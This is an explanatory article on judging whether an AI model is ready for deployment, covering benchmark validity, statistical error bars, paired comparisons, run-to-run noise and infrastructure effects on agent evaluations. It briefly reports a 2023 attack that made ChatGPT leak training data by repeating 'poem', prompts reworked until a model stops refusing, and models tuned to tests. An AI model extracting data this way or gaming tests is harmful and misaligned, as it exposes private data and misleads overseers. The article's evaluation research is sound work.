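# Judging whether an AI model is ready for deployment: benchmark noise, hype, emergent abilities, domain drift and hallucination

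## What a benchmark score can and cannot say about readiness

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Developers run benchmarks on a language model (a program that produces text in reply to a request) before they release it, and they publish some of the scores. Somebody then has to make a deployment decision, which is whether to release, restrict or delay the model, or adopt it for a stated use. That decision depends on how the model will handle requests nobody has seen yet, while a score shows how it did on particular questions under particular conditions.

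AI benchmarks began as a way for a research funder to compare methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had funded AI research for years and struggled to tell whether it was making progress. In the late 1980s, DARPA settled on a common arrangement, with public data for building a system and unseen data for testing it. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), poor results on a 1987 speech benchmark helped bring on a long slump in AI research, and a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 set off the revival. Only later did people use benchmark scores to decide whether a product was ready for a hospital or a law firm, which requires more of a score than comparing methods does.

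### How a score comes about

The benchmark GSM8K, for example, is a collection of grade-school math word problems. Software puts each problem in its own prompt, the text that the model receives, usually with instructions about the form of the answer. The model writes a solution, and a grader, here a simple program, records a 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and a 0 otherwise. The score is the average of these ones and zeros. Evaluators call everything around the model the harness, which includes the prompts, any tools such as web search, the limits on time and length, and the grading. The same model can get a different score with a different harness.

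*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. Only the task and the metric are observable. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks they reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, 17.1% used another language model to judge some of the answers, and 13.0% used human ratings.

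Freiesleben and Zezulka write the average as an error rather than a score:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* a question, *y* its reference answer, *n* the number of questions, and ℓ the penalty, which for exact matching is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A score of 92% is therefore an error of 0.08. People want to know the expected error, which is the average penalty over an endless supply of new questions from the same source. The measured error is a fair estimate of the expected error if the test questions played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one population, and are numerous enough. Weaker conditions are sometimes sufficient, but they widen the margin of error.

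All of these conditions can fail in practice. Test questions can leak into training data. Benchmark writers also often use whatever questions are readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bars calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from AIME problems therefore doesn't test how well a model handles awkward numbers. Even when every condition holds, the estimate applies only to more questions of the same kind, not to a different population such as a law firm's requests.

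### How much rests on these scores

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the fullest account of this reliance. It reviews about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 (about 110 in the published version) that are mainly about the shortcomings of AI benchmarks. More than half date from 2023 or later. Companies treat high scores as worth a lot of money. The review cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI.

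Lawmakers have also relied on benchmarks. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, benchmarks help show that high-risk systems meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They also help determine which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", a label that brings heavier duties. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to matter too for the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act require of large platforms. In the United States, an executive order on AI, since revoked, also included benchmarks.

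The review identifies nine groups of problems, including poor documentation, a narrow focus on English text, commercial pressure, and developers tuning models to the test. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks cannot currently be the only, or even the main, source of the assurance about safety and capability that policymakers want. However, little can be inferred from the number of studies about what share of benchmarks is faulty, because the reviewers deliberately collected criticism by following citations from one well-known critical article.

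Bean and colleagues are a better guide to that because they started from the proceedings of leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks they reviewed (53.4%) came with any evidence that the test measured what its authors claimed. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. These figures are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately, but only large errors would change the overall picture.

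### From score to ability, from ability to use, from use to decision

Educational testing has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. An exam mark matters because of what it suggests about the pupil, and someone has to justify that inference. For an AI model, evaluators use a score to infer an ability, use the ability to predict behaviour in use, and use that prediction to decide whether to deploy the model. Each step can fail for different reasons.

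A benchmark score depends partly on chance, because a different draw of questions, or a second run on the same ones, would have produced a somewhat different score. Wrong reference answers, leaked questions and badly chosen tasks push scores in one direction, so averaging does not remove these errors. Selective reporting also affects which scores readers see. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, observe that model comparisons have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs, where the builder picks which benchmarks to highlight.

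Even when a score is sound, whether it shows an ability depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which the test measures what its makers say it measures. Eriksson and colleagues describe a medical imaging model that did very well at detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays. Most of the positive images it had learned from also showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and the model was detecting the tube. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%. Patients with drains have already been diagnosed, so the model did best on patients who didn't need its diagnosis.

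How much validity a benchmark needs depends on the claim its score is used to support. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, imagine a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That score is decent evidence that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra problems. It is much weaker evidence of human-expert-level mathematical reasoning, which includes much that olympiad problems don't test. Calling a benchmark "valid" is therefore close to meaningless without saying which claim it is valid for.

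Benchmark scores also don't cover abilities that nobody thought to test. Some of these may be emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predicted from the smaller ones. Others are simply overlooked. Eriksson and colleagues recount a case that existing safety tests had missed. In 2023, researchers found that telling ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever made it output several megabytes of its training data, some of it sensitive.

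A model's tested ability may not carry over to use because of domain drift, a difference between the cases it was tested on and the cases it handles in use. This difference may exist at release or develop later as users and their requests change. Hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, can also make a benchmark score a poor guide to use. Exact-match grading gives zero to both an invented answer and "I don't know", even though a user may act on the invented answer and can easily live with "I don't know".

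The decision to deploy a model depends on values and the consequences of failure as well as on facts. Two organisations could agree on how often a model will fail and still choose differently, because only one of them can catch and reverse the failures.

Each of these links can hold or fail separately. *The Price of Intelligence*, a 2026 study that builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, checked its own chain using four steps from the testing theorist Michael Kane. It reports a failure at the first step, scoring. On six of the nine benchmarks that the main check could cover, models released at different times performed differently in ways that their estimated ability did not explain. Leaked test questions would produce that pattern, but other differences between models from different years might too. The step from these benchmarks to others remained unproven. The combined capability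 estimate did pass the check on extrapolation, since it rose with release date across 757 models (a rank correlation of 0.88) and tracked two outside measures. The outside measures are stronger evidence than the correlation with date, which is not very impressive by itself because nearly everything about AI models has gone up with time.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) shows why inferences that are sound separately may not support a broader conclusion together. For example, a benchmark study might establish that a model answers legal questions well when the prompt includes the relevant text. A law firm might separately establish that memos drafted with the model, after a lawyer's review, contain few defects on a sample of its own cases. Even if both studies are sound, together they do not show that the model is fit for legal research in general. The firm's result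 does not depend on the benchmark result, and the studies have very little in common beyond their legal subject matter. Reynolds proposes comparing the end of one study with the start of the next on five points (object, population, conditions, outcome and period) before joining them. Reynolds concedes that Kane's theory already has room for this. The problem in AI is that different parties run the studies and someone else combines the results afterwards.

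Vendors advertised legal research tools as hallucination-free because the tools retrieved documents before answering. A preregistered evaluation, whose plan the researchers fixed in advance, later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

### Who decides, and what they can see

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the American standards institute, names developers, third-party evaluators and deployers as groups that evaluate AI systems. All three make or inform deployment decisions, but they use very different evidence.

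Before release, a model's developer has the most information about the model. The developer has the training data and the results left out of the announcement, and can rerun any test. But it knows much less about its future customers' work. It also wants to release the model, and Eriksson and colleagues cite researchers who describe a direct mismatch between the incentive to publish a new model and the incentive to evaluate it well.

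Outside evaluators, whether companies or government bodies, have less at stake in the release and usually less access to the model. Many can only send it requests and read the replies, which Eriksson and colleagues list as an obstacle to a rigorous audit. Money is also short, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of government evaluators in ten jurisdictions. But outside evaluators can add a test that the developer has never seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that uses blind test data, starting with models that handle images and text.

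An organisation adopting a model knows its own staff, documents and customers, but often knows the model only through published scores. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, call this the decision-maker's dilemma. A manager told that a model has an "11% hallucination rate" still does not know what the 11% is a share of, which users it applies to, or under which conditions. Schwartz and Waters also describe a workplace study in which employees' work became more intense and fragmented with generative AI, where capability scores alone might have led a manager to expect time savings. They are arguing for their own testing programme, but *More than Marketing?* (2024), which draws on interviews with practitioners, also concludes that most benchmarks offer limited information for practical deployment decisions.

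*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), suggests that adopters ask what exactly a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. This takes an afternoon's reading. Running the model on the organisation's own cases takes more work but tells it more, and NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a draft four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own goals. Still, nobody sees the whole chain from development to use, because the developer's evidence mostly covers the product itself and the adopter's covers how it performs in their organisation.

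### Useful enough and safe enough

"Ready" covers two judgements that need different evidence. A model is useful enough if it does the intended job well under ordinary conditions. It is safe enough if the harm it might do, including rare harm and harm from misuse, is acceptable to the decision-maker.

NAAIMES advises testing a model for a customer-service application under conditions that imitate real use, with realistic prompts and tasks of realistic difficulty. An evaluator who wants to find the upper limit of what a model can do, which is often what matters for misuse, may instead rework the prompts over several runs until the model stops refusing and performs as well as it can. The guidance also distinguishes capability tests from tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in some way) and tests of safeguards (whether an attacker can get round the protections). A high score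 on a hacking test may suggest that a model would be useful to a security team, but it may also concern whoever must decide whether to release the model publicly.

A model's usefulness depends on the user's aim. An employer screening job applications may care most about not missing strong candidates, or most about filtering out weak ones, and which model is better may depend on which of these the employer prioritizes.

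A benchmark's label does not establish what its scores can be used to judge. Eriksson and colleagues cite research that found scores on many widely used safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as an advance in safety while serious safety problems persist.

### Two ways to be wrong

Because a benchmark score is partly noise, relying on one can lead a decision-maker to release a model that is not ready or hold back one that is. People worried about AI risk tend to focus on the first error and people selling models on the second, but both errors harm people. When a hospital rejects a sound diagnostic tool, for example, some patients are worse off without ever knowing it.

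In a hypothetical case, a company requires a score of 90% on a test of 200 independent questions. A model whose true rate (the score that endless testing would give) is 88% will pass by luck about 23% of the time. A model with a true rate of 92% should pass, but it will fail about 12% of the time. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true rate, is about two points here. Raising the pass mark to 92% cuts the weaker model's chance of passing to about 5%, but the better model then fails about 43% of the time. Keeping the pass mark at 90% and using 2,000 questions reduces both error rates to below 1%.

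The right pass mark therefore depends partly on which error does more harm. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) rejects a universal accuracy threshold and recommends that assessors weigh the uncertainty together with the severity of the consequences, including whether anyone can detect an error and reverse it. Thin evidence is enough to release a tool that suggests headlines to an editor, but not one that sets drug doses, even if the two have identical scores.

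Adding questions to a benchmark reduces only the error due to chance. The X-ray model would have passed a test of a million images just as easily, as long as most of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain.

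## How much of a score difference is chance

Most buyers compare models with each other rather than with a fixed pass mark, so chance can affect both scores. Suppose a software firm uses a model that scored 78% on a benchmark of 500 coding tasks, and a new model scores 80% on the same tasks. Switching would cost money, so the firm wants to know whether the new model is really better at this kind of task or whether a different 500 tasks might easily have reversed the order.

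The statistical methods for this are old and routine in other sciences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted them for AI developers, who mostly printed the highest score in bold without checking whether chance could explain the lead. The formulas assume that the questions are a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones. If the firm cared only about these 500 tasks, and each model always gave the same answers, the new model would be better by ten tasks, with no uncertainty to estimate.

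### The margin around one score

When a grader marks each answer right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of questions. For the current model this is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 500) = 0.0185, or 1.9 points. For the new model it is 1.8 points. (If the grader gives partial credit, the evaluator instead divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n.) Because *n* sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

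Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 74.4% to 81.6% for the current model and 76.5% to 83.5% for the new one. The 95% means that if many evaluators each drew 500 fresh tasks and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the model's true rate.

The figure 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which averages of many independent results tend to follow. Averages on small tests may not follow it closely enough. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found that the usual intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula does worst when a model gets every question right on a 20-question test, because it then gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or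 the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% for a score of 20 out of 20. With 500 tasks the choice hardly matters, since the Wilson formula moves the ends of the current model's interval by about 0.2 points.

### The margin around a difference

If the two models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

which here comes to 2.6 points. The 95% interval for the new model's lead then runs from −3.0 to +7.0 points. It includes zero, so the scores are compatible with no difference at all, and even with the current model being slightly better.

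But both models did the same 500 tasks, and an unluckily hard set would have hurt both of them. A paired comparison removes this shared luck by comparing the models task by task. Suppose the firm gets hold of the detailed results:

| | New model solves it | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Current model solves it | 360 tasks | 30 tasks |
| Current model fails | 40 tasks | 70 tasks |

Only the 70 tasks on which the models disagree help decide which one is better. Each task counts as +1 if only the new model solved it, −1 if only the current model did, and 0 otherwise. The average is 10/500, or two points, as before. The variance of these differences is 70/500 − 0.02² = 0.1396, so the standard error is √(0.1396/500), or 1.7 points, down from 2.6 with no extra testing. The interval narrows to between −1.3 and +5.3 points but still includes zero, so the firm can't conclude that the new model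 is better.

McNemar's test (1947) reaches the same conclusion more simply. If the two models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and 70 tosses split 40–30 or more unevenly about 28% of the time.

Pairing helps most when the models are very alike. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of McNemar's test to check whether making a model cheaper to run has reduced its accuracy. A compressed model mostly fails on the same questions as the original. If both score about 50% and they disagree on 10% of questions, pairing cuts the variance of the score difference to a fifth. Kübler and colleagues could detect losses as small as 0.3 points, which many developers would have dismissed as noise.

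A paired comparison requires each model's result on every question, which two published averages don't provide. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the paired differences and their standard errors alongside the scores.

### How many tasks would settle it

Failing to show a difference is not the same as showing that there isn't one. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. If the new model's true lead is two points, a paired test on 500 tasks will detect it only about 22% of the time. The number of tasks required for 80% power, a common target, is

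$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ_D² is the variance of the task-by-task differences (0.1396 in the example) and δ is the true difference the firm wants to detect. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% power. Detecting a two-point lead takes about 2,700 tasks, or about 6,500 without pairing. Solving for δ instead shows that 500 tasks can reliably detect a lead of about 4.7 points or more.

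Miller uses this kind of calculation to suggest that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. In the worked example behind that advice, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. That figure should be about 730, because the example's stated assumptions give a variance of 1/12, not 1/9. However, the example also leaves out randomness in the models' answers. With one random answer per question and the amount of randomness Miller assumes elsewhere, the requirement rises to about 3,600. So 1,000 questions is a reasonable minimum for detecting large differences, but far too few for many of the differences that developers announce.

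Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied the 80% standard to two public leaderboards. MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, has 12,032 questions, but four of the nine gaps between neighbours in its top ten were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons did not meet the standard. The standard requires a lead of about 2.8 standard errors, while the usual significance test requires 1.96. Some of the gaps that Kotawala calls unresolved are real, and a few would pass the usual test.

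Safety comparisons are even harder because harmful answers are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a 2026 study of eight safety test suites, calculates that the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting a fall in a model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. For HarmBench, one of the best-known suites, with 400 prompts, the chance is below 20%.

### Questions that come in groups

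All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading benchmark, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages of text. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several questions wrong at once, so a passage with 16 questions provides much less information than 16 unrelated questions would. Miller's correction therefore works with whole groups. In a slightly simplified form it is

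$$SE_{\text{grouped}} = \frac{\sqrt{D_1^2 + D_2^2 + \dots + D_G^2}}{n}$$

Here *G* is the number of groups. To get *D* for a group, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from each question's score and adds up the differences. When a model does well or badly on a whole group, the differences mostly have the same sign, so *D* is far from zero and the standard error grows. If the questions in a group have nothing in common, the differences partly cancel, and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error.

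Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, using results from Anthropic's models. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and barely changed on RACE-H. The number of questions alone is not enough to predict how much the correction will change the standard error.

For groups of equal size, survey researchers use a shortcut of multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between questions in the same group. Suppose the firm's 500 tasks came in 100 groups of five, and the task-by-task differences had a correlation of 0.2 within groups. The variance would be 1.8 times as large and the standard error would rise from 1.7 to 2.2 points, as if the benchmark had about 280 independent tasks.

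Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary with the choice of problems on GSM-Symbolic, a maths benchmark that produces many variants of each problem from a template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When the 100 problems were ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points.

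The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which an AI system changes code and automated tests check the result. Its tasks come from 12 software projects, and results on tasks from the same project were only slightly correlated. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Qiu also found that resampling the groups afterwards doesn't correct for such an uneven selection. With just two projects, the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. Estimating the correlation from other systems' earlier results worked far better.

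Grouping also affects real rankings. When Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as groups, six of the nine gaps in the top ten were unresolved, up from four.

### Noise from the questions and noise from the answers

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The two add up exactly:

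$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_{x}\big[\operatorname{E}_{\epsilon}[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{\epsilon}[A]\big]$$

*A* is the model's score on a question, *x* is the question, and ε is the randomness in the answer. The left side is the total variance. On the right, the data variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and the prediction variance measures how much its results vary across repeated answers to the same question.

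Real models fall somewhere between two extremes. At one extreme, a model always solves the same 78% of tasks and never solves the rest. At the other, it has a 78% chance of solving each task. Both models have the same expected score and the same standard error of 1.9 points on 500 tasks. Rerunning the first model on the same tasks would produce an identical score, because all its noise is data noise. The second model's score would vary from run to run, and the average of many runs would come very close to 78%.

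Averaging *K* runs divides the prediction variance by *K* but does not change the data variance. In the firm's comparison, suppose that 0.10 of the paired variance of 0.14 is prediction variance, which would make each model's score vary by about one point from run to run. Ten runs of each model would cut the 0.10 to 0.01 and reduce the standard error of the difference from 1.7 points to 1.0. If the lead were still two points, it would just about pass the usual test. However many runs the firm did, it would need more tasks to get the standard error below 0.9 points.

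An evaluator who runs 500 tasks ten times and puts all 5,000 results into the basic formula, as if they came from 5,000 different tasks, would get a standard error of 0.6 points for the current model's score. That is far too small unless the model is as erratic as the imaginary one. Miller advises averaging the runs for each task first, then calculating the standard error from the 500 averages.

How much is there to gain? Wang gives typical figures for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, and a model that scores about 50%:

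| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone helps only moderately. Using both helps much more, because pairing removes most of the data noise and averaging removes most of the prediction noise. The last column shows the gap an evaluator has to observe. The true gap would have to be larger for 80% power.

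Wang measured these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. Models trained in similar ways on similar data tend to do poorly on the same questions. Wang also found that the total variance of a paired difference, with one run per model, is often close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score. Someone with only the published scores can therefore use the standard error of either score as a rough standard error for the difference. For the firm, this gives about 1.8 points, compared with 1.7 calculated from the detailed results.

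The rule follows if two models have the same chance of success *u* on any given question, and *u* varies between questions according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. Most questions are then either quite easy or quite hard for both models. The variance of the difference between their scores on each question is 2u(1 − u), which averages to exactly p(1 − p) over this distribution. Wang found that the distribution fits real results well.

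The rule underestimates the noise on multiple-choice tests where models score little better than guessing, and closely related models can differ by much less than it predicts. Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, and the analysis does not correct for grouped questions.

With enough averaging, any difference, however small, becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models with a 60% and a 61% chance of success on every question. An evaluator can prove that the second is better, but must decide separately whether one point is worth paying for. Averages also describe a typical single attempt, while some developers report the best of many attempts.

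### Turning down the randomness

Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature just to reduce prediction noise. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a true-or-false test ranges evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so each question becomes a certain success or a certain failure. The total variance of a single answer is 1/4 either way, but the data variance triples from 1/12 to the full 1/4, so repeated runs can no longer reduce any of the total. Wang found the same shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

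For tests where the model answers with a single word or letter, Miller recommends using the probability that the model gives to the right answer as the score. This removes the prediction noise without changing how the model behaves, but it doesn't work if the model has to reason at length before answering.

It works even less well for agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps to finish a task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models with two sets of agent software at two temperature settings, one of them zero. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

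The 6.0-point difference is for the most extreme pair out of ten. With the median standard deviation of 1.5, two repeats picked at random would typically differ by about two points. Many announced improvements are also about two points, and most papers on agents report a single run.

Temperature zero did not make the scores steadier. Tiny rounding differences in the computation can still change a word, and an agent's later steps build on its earlier ones. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) while working on a problem in Django, a web framework. Then the wording differed slightly, and so did the first search of the code. One run ended with a correct fix, and the other put the new code in the wrong place. Temperature zero also changed what the researchers were measuring, as one model, DeepSWE-preview, fell from 31.4%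 to 20.4% with one of the two sets of software.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement 36 runs. These figures account only for prediction noise. Nine runs can show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not that it would be better on another 500, because all nine share the same data noise. A firm choosing an agent for its own work needs to know how the agents compare on tasks outside the benchmark.

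Repeated runs also show how consistently an agent solves the same task. With the other set of software, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run, but only 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts. A firm that plans to run an agent once and rely on the result should know both numbers.

Some errors don't shrink with more runs or more questions. Evaluators often use one wording of the prompt and, for open-ended answers, one language model as the judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) points out that the usual error bars ignore both choices. If a different judge would have moved the score by three points, a larger test narrows the interval but leaves it centred on the wrong score. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, Messing found that intervals labelled 95% became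 less reliable as the sample grew.

### Error bars on leaderboards

Leaderboards that show uncertainty usually attach one error bar to each model, but a single bar can't show how certain every comparison is, because that depends on both models. Suppose the maker of the new model, which scored 80%, releases an update that scores 82% on the same 500 tasks, having gained 12 tasks and lost 2. The two versions disagree on only 14 tasks, so the standard error of the difference is 0.7 points, and the update is almost certainly better. The new model's lead over the firm's current model is also two points, but that lead could easily be luck.

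Wang makes this argument about Chatbot Arena, which combines all of a model's contests into one rating, and about CRUXEval, which compares every model with one reference model. Either method gives each model a single error bar but loses information specific to each pair. Wang's solution is to publish the standard error for every pair. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, instead extends Miller's paired and clustered formulas to any number of models within one statistical model. Comparing many models also raises the risk of finding leads that are due to chance. A leaderboard of ten models has 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about two pairs as different.

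The error bars on many charts are also too short. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, observes that when AI companies show error bars at all, they nearly always plot one standard error on each side. Such a bar captures the true rate only about 68% of the time, yet readers tend to take a gap between two bars as proof that one model is better. For the firm's current model and the 82% update, bars of one standard error run from 76.1% to 79.9% and from 80.3% to 83.7%, so they don't touch. But two equally good models would show a difference in scores this large by chance about 11% of the time, going by the scores alone, without pairing. The 95% intervals, which are about twice as long, overlap by three points.

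Longer bars, such as 95% intervals, can make a real difference look like chance. When the 95% intervals of two independent scores only just touch, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 0.6% of the time. For paired results, even heavy overlap doesn't show whether the difference is chance. The update's interval is about seven points wide and overlaps its predecessor's by about five, although the update is clearly better. Arawjo still prefers 95% intervals, and suggests fading the bars out at the ends so that readers don't treat the edge as a sharp cutoff. A chart should at least have a label explaining what its bars show. Arawjo found that many don't, though METR, an organisation that tests AI models, labels its 95% intervals clearly.

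### Whether a benchmark can separate the models

How much noise matters depends on the size of the differences a benchmark is supposed to reveal. A one-point error is harmless when the candidates are 20 points apart but can change their ranking when they are all within two. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signal-to-noise ratio for developers, who often train small models on several datasets and use the best dataset for an expensive large model. Signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar-sized models, divided by the group's average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over the last few saved versions from its training, divided by the average of those scores.

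This noise comes from training, where a little more training can temporarily raise or lower a score. It is different from Wang's data noise and not quite the same as his prediction noise. For one group of models with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scores on the science benchmark ARC Challenge varied within a range of 1.7 points over the final 30 saved versions.

Heineman and colleagues tested the signal-to-noise ratio on 30 benchmarks with results from 465 models (the paper's abstract gives 375). In the main experiment, they used models trained on 25 different datasets and measured how often the ranking of two small models matched that of two larger ones trained on the same data. Signal and noise each predicted this poorly alone, but their ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks (R² = 0.626). In a separate experiment, the researchers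 predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's score from smaller models. Their errors tended to be larger on noisier benchmarks, though this relationship was weaker (R² = 0.426).

They then tried two ways to improve the ratio. Averaging each model's score over several saved versions raised the share of correct rankings on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Scoring each model by the probability it assigned to the correct answer, instead of grading its answers right or wrong, helped much more. On the programming benchmark MBPP, this raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 and the share of correct rankings from 68% to 95%. Small models rarely write a fully correct program, so nearly all their attempts are graded as failures, but the probabilities they assign to correct programs still differ measurably.

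These results are only indirect evidence for someone choosing a finished model. The models in the ranking experiment went up to a billion parameters, and a measure that helps developers pick training data may not help a firm pick a product. Users also have to work with the program the model writes, even if it gave some probability to a better one. But a buyer can still apply the principle by comparing the spread of the candidates' scores with the standard error of the difference between two scores.

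More questions did not always help, either. MMLU, a general-knowledge test, has 57 subjects, and the 16 with the best ratios ranked models more reliably than the whole test did. The shorter test no longer covers the other 41 subjects, though some of those may be worth dropping. An earlier review had found 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, and ten of these were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

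## Test set-ups, faulty tasks and leaked answers

Repeating a test doesn't correct a faulty grader or stop a model from looking up the answers. The software firm comparing a 78% model with an 80% model could run each one ten times and get precise scores that are still distorted by these problems. Catching them requires checking the test's set-up, the tasks, and how the model got its answers.

### The machine the test runs on

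A model answering a multiple-choice question only has to produce text, so the computer hardly matters. But a coding agent installs software and runs programs, and it can fail because the machine runs out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes this problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the testing system. Most of these faults had nothing to do with the model's ability.

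The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut a task down as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the official leaderboard's system allowed temporary excesses. To find out how much this mattered, the engineers ran the same Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, under six settings, ranging from a limit at exactly the recommended amount to no limit.

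| Resource limit | Runs lost to system errors | Score compared with the strictest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No difference beyond chance (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Giving the agent up to three times the recommended resources prevented crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond three times, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the agent was now solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out. For example, some AI models begin a task that involves fitting a statistical model by installing a large set of Python packages. Under a tight limit, the machine runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models avoid this by writing the maths from scratch. Tight limits therefore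 favour agents that use few resources over agents that make good use of a big machine, and loose limits do the reverse.

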